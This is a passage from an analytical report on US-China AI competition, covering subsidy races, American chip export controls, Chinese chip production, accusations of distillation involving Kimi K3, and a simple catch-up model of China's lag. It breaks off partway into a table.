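Between 2009 and 2016, one-third to two-thirds of subsidies followed a rival's in this sense. After 2020 the share was often 60–80% or more, especially when China or the United States had moved first. Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues also find in *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (2026) that other countries frequently follow when one subsidises a strategic sector. They warn of an expensive arms race that leaves everyone worse off.

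The definition depends only on timing, so coincidences count as responses. Coincidences become more common when governments hand out more subsidies, and selective measures of all kinds rose from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to about 1,900 a year in 2022–24. Suppose half of all subsidies had come within a year of a rival's by chance. If every government then subsidised the same products 1.7 times as often, again at random, the share would rise to 1 − 0.5^1.7, or about 70%. Chance alone could therefore produce an increase about as large as the one Martín Espejo found.

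Governments also react to the same crises. Jakubik and colleagues count at least 305 measures in 2026 that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East, all announced in the war's first two months. Two countries that subsidised fertiliser that spring would count as leader and follower even if neither knew about the other's subsidy. The pandemic and the chip shortage that came with it gave all three large economies a reason to support chipmaking at about the same time.

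Governments probably respond to each other to some extent. The EU, for example, openly worried that American subsidies for clean technology would draw investment across the Atlantic. But the rates at which one government's subsidy follows another's are descriptive, as Martín Espejo acknowledges, so the 70% figure is not the probability that one subsidy causes another. To estimate that probability, a researcher would need to subtract the matches expected by chance and from shared crises.

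The matching figures have two further limits for AI. They tally measures rather than money, so a small grant counts as much as a multi-billion-dollar programme. They also rely on customs categories, which cover physical goods, so they are relevant to chips and servers but not to AI models.

The data also offer almost no support for the restraint claim. Nearly all subsidies are still in force a year after they begin, in all three economies and every period. Because governments so rarely withdraw subsidies that quickly, there are few chances to observe whether a rival would do the same.

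### Who turned to advanced technology first

In subsidies for advanced technology, China was the leader. Martín Espejo (2026), in *Subsidising the Chokepoint*, measured the share of each economy's subsidies that went to advanced technology or to goods with both civilian and military uses:

| Period | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–16 | 85% | 33% | 50% |
| 2017–19 | Over 90% | 57% | 50% or less |
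| 2020–22 | Over 90% | 76% | 50% or less |
| 2023–24 | Over 90% | About 76% | 75% |
| 2025–26 | 98% | 76% | 70% |

China chose seven priority industries in 2010 and added targets for domestic components in 2015. The American share jumped in 2017–19, while Washington was raising tariffs on Chinese goods and restricting sales to Huawei. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, followed in August 2022. Most of the shift had happened by then, and the law made it harder to reverse. The European Union passed its own Chips Act in September 2023.

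This order fits an American response to China, and the American measures of those years were plainly about China. Reaction to a rival cannot explain why China went first. China was partly trying to catch up with a country that led in chips, as a supporter of the effort claim could point out. But it was responding to the size of the American lead, not to any increase in American subsidies, which mostly went to other industries at the time. Cutting those subsidies further would not have made Chinese officials feel less behind.

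The CHIPS Act also shows that effort and progress are only loosely connected. Intel received $7.86 billion in grants under the act but has postponed its Ohio factories from 2025 to 2030 or 2031. A Chinese planner who matched the American subsidy would have been responding to factories that had not yet been built.

### China's own reasons to invest

Many of China's reasons for spending on AI would exist without the United States. The State Council's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, sets adoption targets that don't depend on how good American models are. It aims for more than 70% of the relevant users to adopt AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

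One motive is productivity. Investment in technology and manufacturing is helping to make up for the slump in China's property market, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Chinese officials expect cheap AI for particular industries to pay off sooner than frontier models, and hope to avoid the investment bubble that might form around those models.

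Another is the shortage of young workers. China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and its workforce is getting older. Because China makes so many of the world's goods, it has an interest in machines that can do factory work. In 2024 Chinese factories were using over 2 million industrial robots, more than five times as many as American factories. Stanford HAI reports that China installed 54% of all new industrial robots worldwide that year. AI that can see and handle objects would make those robots more useful. Chan describes this kind of AI as a major priority of the five-year plan for 2026–30 and a main target of the new venture fund.

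Provinces and cities add to the spending by competing with each other, and a mayor who wants a local AI company watches other Chinese cities more closely than California. CSIS estimates that 80% of state support for industry comes from local governments, and Chinese policy tends to back whole industries rather than single companies. When the central government names a priority, many places therefore fund their own version of it. Similar local competition in electric vehicles helped build a very successful export industry but cut the industry's total profits by a third between 2017 and 2024.

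Local government support can also end quickly. About a third of industries receive it for only one year, although a quarter receive it for over a decade. A fall in Chinese AI spending might therefore mean that local officials had shifted their support to other industries, even if it came just after an American slowdown.

Some of the same plans are, however, a response to Washington. The five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, particularly in chips. Spending is hard to separate by motive, since a domestic chip may end up in a factory robot, a frontier lab's data centre or a missile.

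### Is China running a different race?

Chan argues that, because of these motives, Chinese policymakers and most of the industry are running several races at once, to make AI more efficient, to get people to use it, and to put it into physical machines. Eric Schmidt warned in 2017 that China would dominate AI by 2030. He and Selina Xu have since argued that American companies are distracted by AGI while China concentrates on near-term uses.

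If China's aim is to spread AI rather than to build the best model, it should be ahead in using it. CSIS compared three surveys and found no agreement:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI, in Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

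Even by Microsoft's figures, about 150 million people use AI in China, compared with 58 million in the United States, because China's population is so much larger. But Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt cloud computing, which makes it harder to put AI into ordinary offices. Beijing may be emphasizing adoption partly because it has yet to solve this problem.

China's different priorities may also be less of a choice than they look. Chan attributes them to Beijing's policy and to the shortage of chips and capital. If the shortage is the reason, Chinese labs pursue efficiency because they cannot get the computing power they would rather have. Pei takes this view of events since DeepSeek became famous for doing more with less. The hope of a cheap shortcut to the frontier has failed, in Pei's opinion, and the first thing DeepSeek did after raising money was to build a large data centre.

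Still, some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about reaching AGI, as Chan notes. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wu was speaking to potential customers and investors, who like ambitious goals, so the speech is weak evidence of what Alibaba would do without an audience to impress. The company's spending is stronger evidence, although a data centre can run an online shop as easily as it can train a frontier model.

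The two descriptions of China are compatible because they are mostly about different people. Officials decide what goes into AI Plus and the venture fund, and they mainly want AI that makes hospitals and factories work better. Managers at Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek decide how much to spend on frontier models. They compare their models with American ones at every release, so they are the most likely in China to react to a change in American effort. Chinese spending also grew fastest at their companies in 2026.

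## How American export controls affect Chinese investment

American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so they can change Chinese investment even if nobody in China is watching how much American companies spend. They can also slow Chinese AI progress while increasing the effort put into it. A ban on American chips leaves Chinese labs with less computing power, which slows model development, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have.

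Suppose a Chinese lab can buy an American chip for 10 or an equally powerful Chinese chip for 15. It buys 100 American chips for 1,000, and Chinese chipmakers sell nothing. If Washington bans the sale and the lab buys 50 Chinese chips instead, it has half the computing power and spends only 750, but all of that money goes to a Chinese company that can spend it on research and factories. If the lab needs at least 80 chips, it spends 1,200, a fifth more than before the ban, for a fifth less computing power.

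Unlike in the example, Chinese chipmakers can't make as many chips as the lab wants, because Washington also restricts the machines and memory they need. The United States has banned sales of both chips and chipmaking equipment. The chip ban helps Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, by keeping out its main competitor, Nvidia, but the equipment ban hurts Huawei.

Controls can change political priorities too. A government that has lost access to one foreign product may expect to lose others, and may pay for domestic versions that no private investor would fund.

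### Four years of tightening and loosening

The first restrictions targeted individual companies, most famously Huawei in 2019. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes that the first Trump administration focused mainly on who might obtain a technology, while the Biden administration looked for what limited China's AI and so restricted chips, equipment, software and memory.

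*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the dates of the main American export controls up to 2024. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cover the most recent steps.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Labs buy weaker chips that Nvidia designs to stay within the limits |
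| October 2023 | Restricts those weaker chips as well | Government sets up a third national chip fund in May 2024 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Companies use memory they had stockpiled; Beijing bans exports of gallium and other metals to the United States |
| April–July 2025 | Blocks the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, then allows it again | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
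| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200 | Beijing restricts imports |
| November 2026 | Restricts foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Beijing threatens countermeasures |

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on the H800, one of the chips Nvidia made for China after the 2022 American export controls.

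Some Chinese companies responded before a control took effect. Advanced AI chips are of little use without high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it by the time the December 2024 controls began, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Comparing spending before and after that month would therefore miss part of the response, or even count it as money China would have spent without the controls.

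Nvidia's H200 chip is the best test so far of what happens when Washington loosens a control. President Trump agreed to allow sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, following months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States. Beijing then held up most of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong. Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why.

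An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 production to equal about 880,000 H100s, so the chips in Hong Kong matched about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year. Beijing would have let them in if it had mainly wanted to match American models quickly. Instead, it accepted somewhat slower progress to protect its own chip industry, at a time when Chinese companies were short of computing power.

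Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, but the November 2026 rule makes this harder. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

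Rented chips make up a substantial part of China's supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put that supply at about 2.8 million H100s, or an eighth of the world's total, including computing power that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counted only the chips that Chinese companies own, and found that they held just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

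China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, but neither ministry said what China would do.

### How much of the chip fund was a response?

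China's national chip fund, often called the "Big Fund", buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers. The government has raised money for it three times:

| Round | Set up | Size (billion yuan) | Planned life | Size per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 139 | 10 years | 14 |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 | 10 years | 20 |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 | 15 years | 23 |

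A third round was about due in 2024 even without the October 2022 controls. The government had set up the second round five years after the first, and it set up the third a little under five years after the second. The third round looks like a response to the controls because it came 19 months after them and, at about $47 billion, was larger than the first two combined.

How much of the third round was a response to the controls depends on how large it would have been without them. If it had only matched the second round, the controls could account for up to 140 billion yuan, or 41% of it. But the second round was 47% larger than the first, and another 47% increase would have brought the third to 300 billion yuan. In that case, the controls could account for at most 44 billion, or 13%. The third round also lasts longer, so it provides only about 12% more money per year than the second.

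Earlier American restrictions may have affected the second round too, since Washington blacklisted Huawei five months before the Chinese government set up that round. But they can't have prompted it, because Chinese officials were already raising the money in early 2018. American chip controls can't explain the first round. In 2014, China was importing most of its chips and wanted to make more of them itself.

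These sums suggest that the 2022 controls explain less than half of the third round and perhaps very little of it. The fund is only one channel, though, and the controls could have had a larger effect on local subsidies, bank loans or companies' purchases. They could also have changed which parts of the chip industry the fund supported without changing the fund's size.

### Research by the affected companies

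Patents might show whether the controls stimulated or damaged Chinese research. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent applications in the fields that Washington restricted with applications in other fields, before and after the restrictions. In the restricted fields, American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to the unrestricted fields. Applications there by Chinese applicants and by applicants from other countries did not fall significantly.

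So the restrictions did not visibly reduce research for the Chinese market, though this is not evidence that they increased it. The study also found that Chinese applications overseas fell, and suggests this was because companies that had hoped to sell to Americans had less reason to invent new products once that market shrank. If so, the controls may have discouraged research at Chinese exporters while encouraging it at Chinese chipmakers.

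Public measures of Chinese AI activity may leave out work that is kept quiet to avoid American sanctions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that announcements of Chinese supercomputers had often led to sanctions, and that in 2022 China stopped submitting its machines to the Top500, the main international ranking. Companies that also fear sanctions may avoid patenting their discoveries.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries must deregulate AI to win, cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found the controls had no negative effect on innovation. It also cites CSIS research describing how Chinese companies "design out" American parts by building products without them, or "design around" the controls by using technology the rules don't cover. Both take research, but the result replaces something the company could previously buy, so a rise in this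 kind of research spending may not immediately improve AI.

### What China can make in 2026

Chinese production of AI chips is growing fast from a small base. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI, the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The 2025 figure for all Chinese companies is calculated from DIGITIMES' growth rate.

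| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia AI chips | 4.5 million | 5.9 million | Epoch AI |
| High-end AI chips from all Chinese companies | About 900,000 | 2.12 million | DIGITIMES |
| Huawei's revenue from AI chips | $7.5 billion | $12 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Advanced wafers a month at SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer | 45,000 | 60,000 | SemiAnalysis |

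Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but its chips are so much weaker that together they will provide less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's best chip has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

Much of this production still depends on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million Huawei chips, Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, 430,000 use memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. The stockpile should run out during 2026. SMIC has enough capacity to make the processors, so memory now limits production. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

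China's memory makers are expanding, and under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year by 2030, at least 13 times its output in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

The controls probably sped up Chinese self-reliance mainly by changing what Chinese labs buy. Before 2022, a lab had little reason to use Huawei's chips, whose software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run.

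Because Nvidia chips are scarce, labs keep trying to use Huawei's. When they run into faults, Huawei can fix the software and design its next chip to suit the labs' needs, which makes its chips more attractive to the next customer. Epoch AI thinks this cycle has begun but is at an early stage. By 2026 DeepSeek was giving Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model, and was running V4 on Huawei chips in its own data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that the collaboration led Chinese cloud companies to order chips sooner and that the price of one Huawei chip rose by about 20%.

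Still, Chinese labs continue to buy Nvidia chips when they can get them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says only that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production, and a boom in demand for AI would have encouraged Chinese chipmakers even without them.

In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), David Edelman, a former Obama adviser, suggests that American restrictions may have strengthened the Chinese officials who wanted a costly programme to develop domestic chips. He says Xi Jinping would have called for domestic chips whatever Washington did, but wonders whether Xi would have had enough political support at home without the restrictions. Edelman concedes that "we may never know".

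Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, says it is fair to conclude that decades of American restrictions have failed to slow Chinese science and technology, but also that nobody can know how Chinese industry would have developed without them. If that is right, rapid Chinese progress can't show that the restrictions failed, because progress might have been faster without them.

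The opposite argument is that Beijing would have sought self-reliance even without the controls. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) that China's leaders have wanted to avoid depending on foreign industry since the "century of humiliation", when foreign powers dominated the country. He expects that if Americans sold them chips, they would use the chips and still develop their own.

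Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports the view that selling chips to China does not persuade it to give up its pursuit of self-reliance. It is weaker evidence about what China would have done without any controls, because Beijing's caution may itself be an effect of them. By 2026 Chinese officials had seen Washington ban chips, allow them, and ban them again, so they had good reason not to let their companies become dependent on the H200.

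The evidence suggests that China's policy of making its own chips predates the American controls, and that the controls mainly gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Since 2025, Beijing's own import restrictions have helped to provide those customers, so Nvidia would not regain the whole market if Washington lifted its controls now.

### Do the controls slow Chinese models?

Even if the controls were responsible for every AI chip Huawei makes, China would probably have more computing power without the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have about 3.4 times the raw processing power of Huawei's 2026 production.

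Chan, who was on the podcast with Edelman, thinks the controls are making it harder for Chinese labs to train large models and keep up with the frontier, while encouraging China to build a supply chain that could free it from American chips. Cai similarly expects costs to rise first and domestic substitutes to come later, with a possible leap in capability only after a long process. But Cai warns that American pressure could lock in the gap between the two countries if Chinese companies merely duplicate each other's work or make poor substitutes.

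In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Elly Rostoum puts the benefit of export controls to the United States at "a handful of years". Believers in the dominance doctrine would value those years much more than people who expect AI to spread slowly would.

Cai points out that the success of Kimi K3 shows the controls have not kept Chinese models far from the frontier. The controls may still have had an effect, since its developer, Moonshot AI, might have done better with more chips. Some of China's progress may also come from distillation, which needs less computing power than developing the same abilities independently.

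Several people also think the chip shortage has made Chinese labs more efficient. Edelman says the labs have had to innovate, and Hugging Face thinks the shortage probably encouraged many of the methods Chinese labs have published. Alexander disagrees. He argues that researchers in both countries were already working as hard as they could on efficiency, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. He adds that people who say scarcity helps Chinese labs never propose making chips scarce for American labs.

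Even if a chip shortage does not help a lab overall, it could change what its researchers work on. A lab that cannot buy more chips may move its engineers from testing new ideas to making existing models cheaper to run. That would make the lab more efficient, but it would still fall behind a lab with enough chips to do both.

### Can a lead be too large?

Some supporters of chip exports argue that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep the American lead modest, because an overwhelming lead would frighten Beijing into working harder. As Alexander presents the argument, domestic chipmaking is something like China's fifth national priority, but China might make it the first and catch up sooner if the lead became too great.

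Alexander replies that the plan is too clever, because it requires America to keep its lead small now so that the lead can be bigger later. He adds that anyone who believes in the plan should stop opposing AI safety rules on the ground that they would shrink the lead. If a smaller lead is useful because it keeps China calm, it should be just as useful when regulation causes it.

The second reply is stronger than the first. Giving up some advantage now to protect a larger one later can make sense, as when a company keeps its prices low to discourage a competitor from building a factory. Whether it does here depends on how much America would give up and how much delay it would get in return. Alexander cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 with no smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at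 its usual rate. With large chip exports, it would add about twice as much.

Suppose China needs ten years to make enough good chips, as Alexander says its planners expect, but could do it in eight if export controls frightened its government. By selling chips, the United States would delay Chinese self-sufficiency by two years, but its advantage would be twofold instead of tenfold for the first eight. That would be a bad trade unless the last two years mattered far more than the first eight. It would be worse if Beijing took the chips and did not slow down, and the sales would achieve nothing if Beijing turned most of the chips away, as it did with the H200.

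Models of races differ on whether a large American lead would provoke China to do more. When the leader increases its effort, the follower reduces its own effort in the contest model but increases it in Richardson's equations. The record so far doesn't settle the question. America's advantage in computing power has grown since 2022, and China's five-year plan for 2026–30 calls for "extraordinary measures" on chips in pursuit of self-reliance in science and technology. But Chinese officials could want self-reliance because they fear the American lead or because they fear losing access to foreign chips.

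That difference matters for the restraint claim. American labs could calm Beijing by slowing down if it fears the lead itself. But if it fears losing access to chips, a slowdown would do little while the controls stayed in place. Chinese companies still couldn't count on buying from Nvidia, so they would have the same reasons to pay for Huawei's chips.

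## How much of China's technical progress depends on American models

An American slowdown could slow Chinese AI even if nobody in China reacted to it, because Chinese labs get part of their progress from American work. They copy a good deal from American models, but they would keep improving with nothing left to copy. The claim that American restraint would slow China depends heavily on how fast Chinese labs would improve on their own, which nobody has measured well.

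### How knowledge gets from one lab to another

A leader's work can speed up a follower through at least seven channels, and a slowdown would affect each of them differently.

| Channel | What the follower gains | If the leader slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods and results | Fewer new papers, but old ones stay useful |
| Open weights | A working model to study and build on | Released models stay available |
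| Distillation | Training examples | Continues until the follower matches the leader's public models |
| Chips | Computing power | No direct effect, since chip sales are a separate decision |
| People | Know-how that is hard to write down | Might increase, if researchers lost their jobs |
| Theft | Weights, research secrets, chip designs | Less that is new to steal |
| Knowing what works | Fewer failed experiments | Past lessons stay known |

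Published research is the most open of these, and each country draws on the other's. Google's 2017 transformer paper helped Chinese labs as much as American ones. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) counts 643 papers from Tsinghua University at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2021 and 2024.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in the investigation that AsiaOne carried, that distillation is attractive because developers can reuse the result of one expensive query. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train an Alibaba model.

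Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April 2026 that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but cannot be used to steal a whole model (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). To do that, a thief would need the file of weights, which probably takes up several terabytes.

Toner's examples of theft involved other kinds of information. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal message channels and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Stolen chip designs have limited value to a company that can't get the chips manufactured. Toner also says that a research secret may fit in a single sentence and that people often carry such secrets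 in their heads when they change jobs, so this way of passing on secrets could be important without leaving any evidence.

The benefit of knowing what works is just as hard to measure. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, but only one works, and each takes a month to test. A lab that tries them in random order will spend an average of four and a half months on approaches that fail. If a rival announces which one succeeded, the lab can skip the failures, even if the rival publishes no details.

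### The dispute over distillation

In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published information about Chinese companies distilling their models. Anthropic gave the most detail, reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of large-scale distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and said that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. China's foreign ministry dismissed the charges, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). In May, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*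 (2026) had already argued that Washington was treating a widely accepted technique as theft.

Toner had already argued against the agencies' main conclusion. She told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, but that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs followed American ones so quickly, and that several other factors were at least as important. In November, an American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work replied that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too.

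Toner's view fits the public evidence better. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a lab might send millions of questions even if they help only a little, because each one is cheap. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while developers train frontier models on trillions. Distilled text may therefore be around a thousandth of the total, although a model can learn much more from a good worked example than from an ordinary web page.

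The agencies' account also conflicts with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 by distilling American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by that January. At most, they could have contributed to later updates. The agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish, but their public case doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained.

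### Kimi K3

The argument became most heated over Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports a Moonshot employee's reply to a White House official's accusation that Kimi had copied Anthropic. The employee, Randy Xia, said that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that if Moonshot had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, it deserved a Guinness world record. Axios dates Fable 5 to June, which would give Moonshot longer, but no more than six or seven weeks.

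Xia's reply is a good answer to the charge that K3 is a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers to train K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot must have started training it well before Fable came out. Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text over several months. It then learns from worked examples and practice tasks in post-training, which can take much less time. Moonshot could have added Fable's answers at that stage, in the last few weeks of training. It could also have used earlier Claude models, several of which appear in the agencies' list.

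K3's results suggest a mixture of copying and original work. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, called it "somewhat distilled" and thought that Moonshot was closer to the Americans in post-training than in pre-training. That is what one would expect if distillation had helped. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that people comparing web pages built by different models preferred K3, which scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631. A model can beat its teacher if it is also trained directly on the task, so Moonshot must have added something of its own. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, K3 got about 39% right, while some American models got close to 90%.

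Outside researchers also defended Moonshot, pointing to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some cited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot most likely designed and pre-trained K3 itself and used American models to improve it. Nobody outside the company can tell how much worse K3 would have been without the American models.

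### What Chinese labs have worked out for themselves

DeepSeek has published some of the best evidence that Chinese labs can make advances of their own. As a language model writes, it stores data on every word so far, which takes up a lot of expensive chip memory when documents are long. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, compressed this data using a method called multi-head latent attention. DeepSeek reported that the data took up 93% less memory than in its previous large model. The company also refined the mixture-of-experts design by splitting a model into many small specialised parts and keeping a few parts that process every word.

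A third DeepSeek method helps models learn to reason. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores them. Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right one. The standard method at the time needed a second large model to predict how well each answer would do. DeepSeek saved the expense of that model by using the group's average instead.

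DeepSeek published this method, group relative policy optimization, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek was therefore already working on training models to reason before o1 showed how well that could work. It later used the method to train R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that learned from automatic checks on its answers instead of worked examples. Training raised R1-Zero's score on a well-known American school mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%.

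R1-Zero is imperfect evidence of independence. DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. As AI-written text spreads across the web, every lab will train on a little of its rivals' output, even if it doesn't intend to.

American developers have borrowed from China too. Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, have both trained models with DeepSeek's group method. mtslive says Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that have become central to American models. Anyone can inspect an open-weight Chinese model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they build theirs, so it is hard to tell how much they have borrowed.

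Chinese labs also learn from each other. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, largely on DeepSeek V3. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, which shows that a Chinese company can now build a capable model without Nvidia. Even so, Meituan isn't independent of American models. In February 2026 some of its researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for training a smaller model.

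A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston for Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. If the United States stopped training Chinese researchers, labs like DeepSeek would lose some of their staff but could still hire many others.

### A catch-up equation

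Estimates of China's lag have stayed within a few months of each other. In May 2025, Recorded Future put it at three to six months. A year later, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. thezvi's best guess for Kimi K3 was six months.

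A steady lag might seem to prove that Chinese labs depend on American ones. To see why it doesn't, it helps to write down a simple model. In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a country adopts new technology faster when it is further behind the frontier, because there is more for it to learn. Adding the follower's own research gives

follower's pace = r + s(L − F)

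Here L and F are the leader's and the follower's capability, and r is what the follower's own research adds each year. The last term is what the follower gains each year by learning from the leader, a share s of the gap between them.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leader advances 12 units a year, the follower's own research adds 6, and s is 1. If the gap is 8 units, the follower advances 14 units a year and gains on the leader. If the gap is 4, it advances 10 and falls further behind. The gap therefore settles at 6 units, where both advance 12 units a year. The leader covers 6 units in half a year, so the follower is six months behind.

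Now suppose the leader slows to 8 units a year. The follower closes the gap for a while, but as the gap shrinks it has less to learn from the leader, so it slows too. After one year the gap is about 3.5 units and the follower is moving at about 9.5 units a year. Eventually the gap settles at 2 units and the follower also moves at 8. The leader has slowed its rival by a third without a treaty, but its lead has shrunk from six months to three.

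If the leader slows to 4 units a year, the follower's own research alone adds more than the leader does. The follower catches up after about 1.4 years and takes the lead. It then moves at 6 units a year, since it has nobody ahead to learn from.

So the leader can slow the follower and stay ahead only if its own new pace is faster than r, the follower's unaided pace. The lag doesn't reveal r. In each row below, the follower starts six months behind a leader that advances 12 units a year:

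| Own research (r) | Share of gap (s) | If the leader slows to 8 | If the leader slows to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
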